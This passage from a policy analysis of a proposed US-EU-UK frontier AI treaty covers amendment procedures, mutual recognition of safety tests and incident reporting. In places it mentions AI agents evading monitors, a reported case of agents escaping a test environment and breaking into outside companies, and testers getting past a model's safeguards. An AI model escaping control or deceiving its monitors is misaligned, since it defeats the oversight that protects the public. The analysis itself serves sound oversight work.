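All of these dates are too late for frontier AI. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about a dozen more versions of its best model before July 2029. But much of the delay arises because ICAO must consult 193 governments and shipowners may have to refit vessels, rather than from the procedures themselves. AI rules could be updated faster because three testing bodies could talk every week and developers would mostly have to run new software.

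A three-party treaty could therefore use tacit acceptance with much shorter periods. The testing bodies might take two months to draft the test and one to collect public comments. Governments would then have two months to object, and developers one month to prepare. The test proposed in January 2027 would become compulsory that July.

The voting rule would need more care. ICAO's rule requires two thirds, or two of the three parties, so the EU and the UK could impose a test on the United States. Under the SOLAS rule, more than a third of the parties must object to block a change, so a single objection would not be enough. If the drafters also copied the tonnage rule, counting covered models in place of ships, the United States would be the only party able to block a change alone.

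It would be simpler to let any one party stop an amendment by objecting and giving its reasons. All three would have a veto, as under ordinary ratification, but a government would have to use it openly and before a deadline. The existing test should stay in force until the parties agree on a replacement. Otherwise a government could get rid of a test by objecting to every replacement.

### Who would draft the annexes

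The testing bodies of the three governments are the obvious candidates to write the technical rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes a general case for such bodies, citing their technical staff, their mandate to work abroad and their ability to bring experts together. It compares three groupings: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group built around the United States and China, and a global one. The United States, the EU and the UK all signed at Seoul, so a three-party committee would be a small version of the first grouping.

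CEPA notes that UK AISI already publishes many of its methods on Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so CAISI and the AI Office could run the same tests and check its results. But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. The institutes also know more about measuring what models can do than about what a rule would cost a developer, so they would need outside comments on their drafts.

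Formal standards organisations such as ISO have better procedures for consulting interested parties, but they are slow. In June 2026 an American committee began work on managing the risks of frontier AI and invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to take part, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee could supply definitions and methods that last several years, but probably not a test that must change twice a year.

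The EU has struggled to get technical standards for AI written on time. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the deadline of April 2025. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, largely because the standards were not ready. A treaty should therefore give every duty a simple default test that applies until the annex is finished.

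Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models much faster, in about ten months, and took comments from hundreds of organisations. They also missed their deadline, but only by about ten weeks. Their example suggests a small group of drafters with a fixed timetable can consult widely without taking years.

Any drafting group would need developers' help because they know their models best. But if only some developers take part, they can shape the rules to suit themselves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the August 2026 framework, and that a coalition from left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

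### The proposals for an American-led body

Several leading developers want a new organisation to write and update the technical rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and would replace outdated tests "perhaps quarterly to start".

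Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would at first consult developers when designing its tests, but would later write secret tests that companies could not train their models to pass. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and wants industry to provide most of the funding. He hopes the American system will become a starting point for international standards.

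Sam Altman has proposed a forum that would be international from the start. It would set standards, analyse risks and offer the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In May, OpenAI had supported an American-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

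The Trump administration considered creating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order went no further. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

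In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) see merit in the FINRA model but want a different design. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for defining what "safe" means. They also expect the EU and the UK to resist an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats for allied governments. The EU's record supports that expectation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, France and the EU have followed regulatory paths that do not assume American leadership.

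If the EU and the UK each held one seat on a 15-member board of the American body, the American members could outvote them on every test. A joint committee under the treaty, with one vote for each party, would give both a real say. The American body could still write drafts for the committee.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that G7 leaders accept AI executives' June proposal for a common standards framework, but change it so that governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and the results are enforceable. It argues that without enforcement, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

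Both changes make sense for a treaty, but the banking precedent is weaker than Brookings suggests. The Basel Committee dates from 1974, not from after the 2008 crisis as the commentary says. National regulators enforce its standards only where their governments have enacted them, though the commentary says the standards were not voluntary in practice. The commentary's stronger example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. It writes rules against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them.

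Brookings also wants standards for how AI companies compete, including access to computing power. Those may be worth having, but they would bring the three governments' disagreements over competition policy into a treaty about dangerous models.

### Legal limits on automatic updates

American courts are wary of letting foreign governments change rules that bind people in the United States. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group accused the Environmental Protection Agency of breaking limits on the pesticide methyl bromide. The parties to the ozone treaty had agreed on those limits at a meeting after the United States joined. A federal appeals court held that the limits were not law enforceable in American courts. If they were, the court reasoned, Congress might have handed lawmaking to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

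A private American body would also face limits. In November 2024 the same court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably could not use that power alone. A similar body for AI could write tests, but a federal agency would have to approve any order to keep a model off the market.

None of this has kept the United States out of ICAO, SOLAS or the Basel Committee. Its agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Coast Guard, turn international changes into American regulations. The Commerce Department could do the same for AI annexes if Congress gave it the power. Congress would also have to allow a faster process, because agencies normally publish a draft and invite comments before they issue a rule, which often takes a year or more.

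The EU protects its lawmaking by requiring the Council to adopt the EU's position before a treaty body takes a decision with legal effects. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied this requirement even to recommendations of an international wine organisation, because they could decisively influence EU law. Article 218 allows advance authorisation, which would spare the Council a separate decision on every AI test.

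The Commission would then have to bring EU rules into line. It can change some details of the AI Act, but not its essential elements. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such a change and can extend this to six. A new test would be easier to add to the voluntary code of practice.

Britain has the fewest obstacles to adopting updates automatically. Since 2015 ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international text as it changes, so an amendment to SOLAS can become British law without a new regulation. Parliament could allow the same for AI annexes, although MPs might want to vote on expensive ones.

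With these domestic steps, six months is an optimistic estimate for changing the annex, and a year may be more realistic. That is much slower than the quarterly updates in Hassabis's plan. The treaty could still allow test questions to be updated that often by keeping them out of the annex. The annex would name the ability to be tested, the method and the minimum number of attempts, while the testing bodies would keep a secret bank of questions and replace any that became too easy for models. Driving tests work similarly. The law requires candidates to pass a theory test, and officials change the questions without asking the legislature.

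In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public should have access to certain European technical standards because they form part of EU law. Keeping the test questions separate from the annex would also let the parties publish the annex in full while preventing developers from training their models on the answers. But the three bodies would have to show one another their questions, or one could quietly make its test easier.

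## Accepting one another's safety tests

Even if the three testing bodies agreed on every test, each might still run them all on the same model. The developer would do the same work three times, and three governments would pay for the testing. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts tests run or certificates issued in another.

Suppose the EU requires testers to give a model 100 attempts at a hacking task, while the United States requires ten. The two could deal with the difference in any of these ways:

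| Approach | What happens to the rules | What the EU accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised rules | Both sides adopt the same number, say 100 | Nothing yet; it can still insist on doing its own test |
| Equivalence | Each side keeps its own number | A model that has passed only the American test, because the EU judges the American rules as a whole to be equally protective |
| Recognition of tests | Each side keeps its own number | The results of a 100-attempt test that an American body carried out under EU rules |

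Equivalence requires the most trust, because a government lets in products that do not meet its own rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD paper (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), identifies only two cases where governments do this for goods in general: the EU's internal market, and Australia and New Zealand. In both cases, the governments share institutions that have no counterpart between the United States and the EU. Recognition of tests is much more common, with over 130 agreements worldwide, and it can be combined with harmonised rules.

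### One model and three testers

Suppose Northlight, the imaginary developer of Heron, wants to release a stronger model called Kestrel, and all three jurisdictions now require testing by law before release. CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office each spend three weeks testing Kestrel for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for loss of control. The AI Office spends a fourth week on manipulation, which only the EU covers. Each week of testing occupies ten officials and five Northlight engineers.

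Under a recognition agreement, CAISI would run the three weeks of common tests for all three bodies. UK AISI and the AI Office would then each take a week to repeat a sample of them. The AI Office would run its manipulation test while CAISI was still running the common tests.

| | Separate tests | Recognition agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of testing, all bodies together | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
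| Weeks of work for Northlight's engineers | 50 | 30 |
| Weeks of work for officials | 100 | 60 |
| Time until release | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The agreement reduces the work by 40%, but it doesn't let Kestrel go on sale any sooner. This is because the sample checks have to wait for CAISI's results, while bodies that test separately can work at the same time. Northlight would save time only if the testers had a queue of models to test.

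The governments may gain more than the company does, because good testers are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier safety at non-profits and government-backed institutes. Officials who do not have to repeat CAISI's work could test another model or develop a better test.

In return, Britain and the EU would have to trust that CAISI had tested the version of Kestrel sold in London and Berlin, had given it enough attempts at the tests, and would report a bad result about an American company to foreign governments. CAISI would also have to tell them if it later found a mistake.

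Resources are also a problem. Most frontier developers are American, so CAISI would do most of the work if the home authority had to test first. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI has far less. The three bodies could instead divide the tests by subject. UK AISI might run the cyberattack tests for everyone, CAISI the biological tests, and the AI Office the loss-of-control tests. Each body would then depend on the other two, giving all three a reason to do the work properly.

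### What happened to the 1998 agreement

In 1998 the United States and the European Community signed an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with annexes for six sectors. Business leaders on both sides had campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. The less ambitious agreement left each side's rules unchanged but let approved laboratories on each side test products against the other side's rules.

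| Annex | Result |
|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Operated from June 2000 to 2006, when the EU added rules on noise and emissions |
| Electrical safety | Never came into operation |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003, after two extra years of preparation |
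| Inspections of medicine factories | Failed at first; revived in 2017 |

By 2016 the two working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade negotiators had expected them to cover, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. Even the telecoms annex mattered less than planned, because in 1998 the EU began letting manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant.

The electrical safety annex failed because OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, did not trust European governments' checks. Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on those governments to inspect European laboratories. But they sent in applications they had hardly reviewed, many of them not in English. OSHA rejected some, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and began charging for the visits, which the European Commission thought broke the agreement. A functioning joint committee could probably have solved the language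 problem, but the two sides barely cooperated.

The Commission concluded in 2004 that it should make no more agreements of this type with the United States. It had learned that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. That same year, though, the two sides easily agreed to recognise each other's approvals of about 49 types of marine equipment, because both already followed the IMO's rules.

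These findings suggest that, for frontier AI, the parties should agree on the tests before they promise to accept one another's results, and that the people who run the tests should help negotiate the promise. If trade officials signed a recognition clause that CAISI's scientists thought unsafe, the scientists could delay it for years, as OSHA did.

### How medicine inspections succeeded

Regulators visit medicine factories to check that each batch is clean and correctly made. The 1998 annex gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to decide whether European inspection systems were equivalent to its own, but the two sides never finished the process. The agency wanted to examine each country's laws and practices, and an official complained that it had not received enough money to do so.

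The United States and the European Union tried again with a different approach. A 2012 American law let the FDA rely on foreign inspectors it found capable, and from 2014 its experts went to Europe to watch officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states. The FDA also had each regulator promise confidentiality and checked its rules on conflicts of interest. *Decision No 1/2017* rewrote the annex in March 2017, and the FDA accepted the first countries' inspectorates that November and the last in July 2019.

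By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). European inspectors had also done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for the EU. The EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* says the aim was to free inspectors for riskier sites. The figures measure work saved and do not show whether medicines became safer. Abdoo, an FDA official, agreed that regulators needed more data.

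The FDA accepts European inspectors' findings about a drug factory, but it still decides whether the medicine can be sold in the United States, and it can send its own inspectors if it has doubts. An AI treaty could separate facts from decisions in the same way. For example, CAISI might report that Kestrel completed a simulated cyberattack in three of 100 attempts. Britain and the EU would accept that figure, but each could decide for itself whether the risk was tolerable.

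The FDA took about five years to audit 28 drug inspectorates. An AI agreement would involve only three testing bodies, so each could spend a few months observing the other two at work. They would have to repeat these reviews more often than the FDA does, because methods for testing AI change much faster than methods for making drugs.

Britain would need an agreement with both the United States and the EU. In 2019, in preparation for Brexit, it signed its own versions of the telecoms, electromagnetic and medicines annexes with the United States. But its 2020 trade agreement with the EU did not include the general recognition of test results that British negotiators had wanted, only special arrangements such as the one for medicine factories. A three-party treaty on AI would therefore give Britain recognition of its AI tests in the EU, which most British manufacturers do not have for their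 products.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators trust one another more than most regulators do. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads in certifying American aircraft, and the EU's regulator, EASA, leads in certifying European ones. The other regulator then "validates" the certificate, concentrating on new technology, unusual compliance problems and points where its own rules differ, and accepting the lead regulator's work on the rest.

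Boeing applied to the American and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX. EASA looked closely at the features it knew were new, including the engines and the cockpit displays. Both approved the aircraft in March 2017.

One of the additions was MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS issued similar commands. The two accidents killed 346 people. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the European regulator that MCAS was new or critical. EASA therefore did not know to examine it.

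Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the United States did. EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review, which covered the whole flight control system and included its own test flights and simulator sessions. It found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also push the nose down. The original certification should have removed that risk, so Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also banned the aircraft from some high-precision approaches, because simulator tests did not fully show that they were safe after a sensor failure.

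EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had steadily reduced the agency's part in projects the FAA had approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Ky promised a more independent role. The agreement survived, and the two regulators still validate each other's certificates.

The same failure could easily happen with AI. Suppose Kestrel can keep notes between sessions, and Northlight describes this to CAISI as a convenience. If the notes also let Kestrel's agents coordinate for weeks without their monitors noticing, UK AISI might never learn that it should test for this. Spending a week repeating CAISI's tests would not help, because CAISI would not have tested for it either.

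The treaty could reduce this danger by requiring developers to send all three bodies a full list of changes since their last model, not just the changes they consider important. Each body should also choose its own sample and be free to add a test that the others didn't think necessary. Above all, Britain and the EU should keep enough expertise to do a full review. EASA could investigate the 737 MAX because it still employed engineers and test pilots able to do so.

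### Two agreements for cars

Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a government authority approves a vehicle or part before manufacturers may sell it. If the German authority approves a headlamp under one of the agreement's regulations, every other party that applies the regulation must accept the approval. The EU, Britain and Japan are all parties to the agreement.

The United States does not accept other governments' vehicle approvals. Since the 1960s, American manufacturers have certified their own vehicles. The safety agency, NHTSA, approves nothing in advance, but it tests cars already on sale and can order a recall. It therefore has no approvals to offer in return, and accepting foreign ones would give foreign officials a role that American officials do not have.

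In 1998 governments made a parallel agreement that the United States could join, and the EU, Britain and later China joined too. The parties agree on common technical rules by consensus, and each enforces them through its own system without having to accept the others' approvals. A party that votes for a rule must begin its domestic procedure for adopting it but does not have to finish. In November 2008 the parties agreed on a rule to make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians, but NHTSA did not propose an American version until September 2024.

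In August 2025 the United States and the EU announced a more ambitious aim for cars. The US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union Framework* says that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". That would be equivalence, the most demanding approach. European road-safety groups objected that American rules did not protect pedestrians as well as European ones.

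The EU's system for frontier AI looks more like American car law than European car law. Nobody has to approve a release, but a regulator can order a recall. Testing by CAISI and UK AISI is still voluntary.

The 1958 model is ruled out for now because CAISI and UK AISI do not issue approvals, so the EU would have nothing to recognise. Even their test results would be an uncertain basis for recognition. If Kestrel did badly in its first week of testing at CAISI, Northlight could withdraw it, and CAISI could do little about that. A testing body that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to test its models less rigorously.

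The 1998 model fits better because it lets each party enforce common tests in its own way. But it too depends on every party having binding rules that can include the tests, and the United States and the United Kingdom still lack such rules. Once both had them, all three parties could adopt common tests, then recognize one another's results one test at a time as their testers gained confidence in each other.

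The EU could take a smaller step now. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the AI Office could treat a report from UK AISI as evidence when deciding what else to examine. This would be useful practice for mutual recognition, but would fall short of it because no one would be required to reciprocate.

### How the institutes already work together

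Britain and the United States have the closest partnership. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, as UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes. In November 2024 they published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using methods that were already public.

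The partnership has continued under President Trump, although his administration renamed the American institute CAISI and changed its mission. In July 2026 the two bodies reported on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to the AI Security Institute, they found it less able to carry out cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley as calling the relationship "very robust", thanks to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which includes both countries.

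Developers have signed separate testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft signed one with each in 2026, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Such contracts let the company decide what each government sees.

All three jurisdictions belong to the international network of institutes that governments set up in 2024. The other seven members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a matching change in the network's mandate.

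The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The third tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The participants mainly studied how to run such tests, since small choices about the set-up can change the score. Recognition needs this groundwork because two bodies cannot rely on each other's results if their tests of the same model give different results.

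The United States was missing from both exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it among the participants in the language tests, and the AI Security Institute does not list it for the agent tests. The United States remains a member of the network, but the network has less experience of testing with the Americans than that membership suggests.

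The AI Office has started to catch up with UK AISI. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation, while UK AISI had tested 16 models. Four months later, the AI Office was one of three members that ran the network's cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

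Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the British and European bodies should agree on who evaluates which systems, and eventually recognise each other's results. They think a memorandum between the two would be a good start. A wider agreement may come first. In November 2026, British and European proposals for a "digital partnership" covered both AI and cybersecurity (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

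The institutes have good reasons not to share everything. Details of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help an attacker, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Companies also show testers trade secrets. The EU is not part of the Five Eyes, so Britain may be unable to give it a result that draws on American intelligence.

The AI Office's legal powers create another difficulty. UK AISI cannot punish anyone, which may be one reason companies open their models to it. If UK AISI passed a worrying result to the AI Office, the Commission could use that result to start an investigation that ended in a fine. Northlight might then stop cooperating with UK AISI. A treaty could let the Commission act on shared results to prevent serious harm but require it to gather its own evidence before fining anyone. The problem would be much smaller once UK AISI had a legal right of access.

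### The promised cybersecurity agreement

In the August 2025 trade framework, the United States and the EU also said they would commit to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. They confirmed that, in the meantime, American laboratories can use the 1998 telecoms annex to check wireless equipment against the EU's cybersecurity rules.

Progress has been slow. The EU adopted the tariff part of the framework in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The same week, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still asking the EU and the US to start a work programme on cybersecurity. More than fifteen months after the promise, the two sides do not appear to have published a draft.

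DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposes starting with a few types of product. Officials would compare EU and US requirements line by line and accept each other's test results where the requirements matched. This is sensible advice after the experience of 1998, but it concerns products such as connected devices, and a laboratory that can check whether a router encrypts its traffic may not be able to test whether Kestrel can break into a bank's computer systems.

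The German Marshall Fund (GMF) nevertheless wants to build a transatlantic working group on frontier AI around the agreement, which would give the group a legal base and a reason to meet. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* adds that Europeans will have more success in Washington if they talk about cybersecurity or catastrophic risk instead of "AI safety", a phrase that has become politically contentious there.

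The drawback is that AI testing would become part of a trade dispute. By July 2026 the talks were moving on to digital regulation. In *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs*, Kroet and Pandiello (2026) expected Washington to press for changes to EU technology rules. American negotiators might offer to recognise European tests only if the EU weakened the AI Act. The working group could still be useful, but the testing bodies should not let their cooperation depend on it.

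### Would companies choose the easiest tester?

If any one of three bodies can clear a model for all three markets, developers have a reason to pick the most lenient. The bodies may then compete for business by lowering their requirements. TACD (2001), an alliance of American and European consumer groups, warned that mutual recognition makes it easier for industry to evade regulation. It also feared that regulators who had tied their procedures together would find it harder to improve them.

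Existing recognition schemes support the concern that applicants will seek approval wherever the requirements are easiest. Australia and New Zealand recognise each other's professional licences, and an official Australian review reported worries about "shopping and hopping", where people qualify in the place with the easiest requirements and then move. In the EU, a carmaker can choose which national authority approves a model, and the approval is valid in every member state. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and American authorities exposed the cheating in 2015. The EU then let the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

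A treaty can fairly easily prevent companies from shopping for a lenient tester by assigning the tests. If CAISI always tests American models first, or UK AISI always runs the cyberattack tests, Northlight cannot choose its tester. But assigning tests by nationality does not stop a home tester from favouring its own companies. The German authority had failed to catch Volkswagen's software, so Volkswagen did not need to look for a lenient authority abroad. Because most frontier developers are American, favouritism at home is a more serious danger for this treaty than shopping.

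Comparing results across several models can reveal an unreliable tester. One clean report from CAISI would prove little, because a model that succeeds at a forbidden task in 2% of attempts will still show no successes in a 100-attempt test about 13% of the time. Suppose, though, that CAISI reported no successes for five such models, and UK AISI repeated the test and found a rate near 2% for each. An honest tester running the same test would get five clean results by chance only about once in 24,000 times, so either CAISI was running the test differently or it was not reporting what it saw.

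The treaty should let the other parties see CAISI's full records in that case, and let them suspend recognition of one kind of test while keeping the rest. The 1998 agreement had procedures for suspending a laboratory. If recognition were suspended, Northlight would have to go back to separate testing in London and Brussels, so the company would have its own reason to want CAISI to be strict.

TACD's fear that rules would freeze is harder to answer. If UK AISI invented a much better test for loss of control, a recognition agreement could oblige Britain to keep accepting results from the old one until the annex changed. Letting each party run extra tests at any time would solve this but could bring back the duplication. A reasonable compromise would let a party add a test at its own expense for up to a year, if it gave the other two the method and its reasons for adding it. By then the three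 should have added the test to the annex or decided they did not need it.

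## Reporting incidents and checking compliance

A model that passes every test can still do harm, and the government that learns of it first may not be the one whose citizens are in danger. A duty to report serious incidents seems the easiest part of a treaty to agree on, because the parties would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, the duty would place little burden on a careful developer, and much of the law already exists. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting rules, and the EU has its own.

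Even rivals have made similar agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis. About nine months after the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a similarly modest first step for AI, with regular updates and perhaps a promise to make contact when something urgent happens. But a promise to report "serious incidents" means little until governments agree on which incidents are serious, and existing rules differ widely on this.

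### What developers must report now

| | What counts | Whom to tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
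| California | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", with California's definition of catastrophic risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
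| US federal arrangements | No general duty | CAISI, if the developer chooses | No deadline |
| UK arrangements | No duty specific to frontier AI | UK AISI, if the developer chooses | No deadline |

The EU deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, according to the text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The first report can be incomplete. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. In New York the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), so a company there cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion.

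The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. If spies copied a frontier model, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office under the EU code, but would have no duty to tell California unless someone was harmed. Reporting rules everywhere largely omit near misses, where serious harm could have happened but did not. The EU code mentions them only as background to an incident that did occur.

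Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The European Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that principle will hold in practice.

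### The July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a locked test environment and broken into outside companies. This incident is a good test of these rules. We assume that nobody was hurt and that the damage was far below a billion dollars.

OpenAI has signed the EU code, which names cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a developer must report within five days. But at least some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the AI Act's duties generally begin when a model reaches the market. OpenAI's duty to tell the AI Office would be clear only if the incident involved a model already on sale in Europe. The Commission could have done little at the time if OpenAI had not reported the incident, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

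California's clause on loss of control would not apply, because nobody was injured. The clause on deception would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could easily spend the whole 15 days disputing whether those conditions were met. New York's law, which was not yet in force, would have raised much the same question and allowed less time to answer it.

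Neither CAISI nor UK AISI had a legal right to be told. The companies that the agents broke into might have had to notify a privacy regulator, since British and EU data protection law usually requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours. The regulator would then have learned which records were exposed, but probably not that an AI system had escaped its developer's control.

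OpenAI made the incident public anyway, but another company might not. A treaty that copied California's definition would not cover the kind of event that most alarmed the industry in 2026. So the three governments could agree quickly that incidents should be reported but still argue for a long time over what counts as an incident.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The fastest precedent is the treaty that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That summer, experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in under four weeks. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later because it needed the consent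 of only three states.

If an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, the government responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the steps it is taking to protect people. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open day and night. Governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

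The convention's record is mixed. Japan began informing the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the agency's head soon asked for faster and fuller reports. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that could explain it. In 2019, a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that the cloud most probably came from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which denied responsibility. The levels over Europe were too low to threaten health, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that the duty to report never applied.

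An AI treaty could borrow most of the Early Notification Convention's arrangements, including the contact points and the short list of facts to send first. But Sweden found out about Chernobyl by measuring radiation that had drifted across its border. An AI agent that escapes inside a company's own computers may leave no trace that a foreign government could detect. The Convention binds governments that usually know about an accident at a nuclear plant, but an AI treaty would first have to make sure that the company told its own government.

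The trigger should therefore include events in which nobody was hurt. A workable list would cover the theft of a covered model's weights, a model's unauthorised entry into an outside system, a model's escape from a controlled environment, and deception that defeats monitoring, as well as death and serious damage. The developer could have 72 hours to tell its home authority, which would then have 24 hours to tell the other two authorities. The total of four days is within the EU code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. For damage to critical infrastructure, each step would be limited to 24 hours to meet the code's two-day limit.

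State law would make the treaty's reporting rule easier to apply in the United States. California lets its emergency office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and developers that follow the designated rule then also comply with state law. New York's law has a similar clause. If Congress authorised the Commerce Department to adopt the treaty's rule, developers could file one American report instead of several. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

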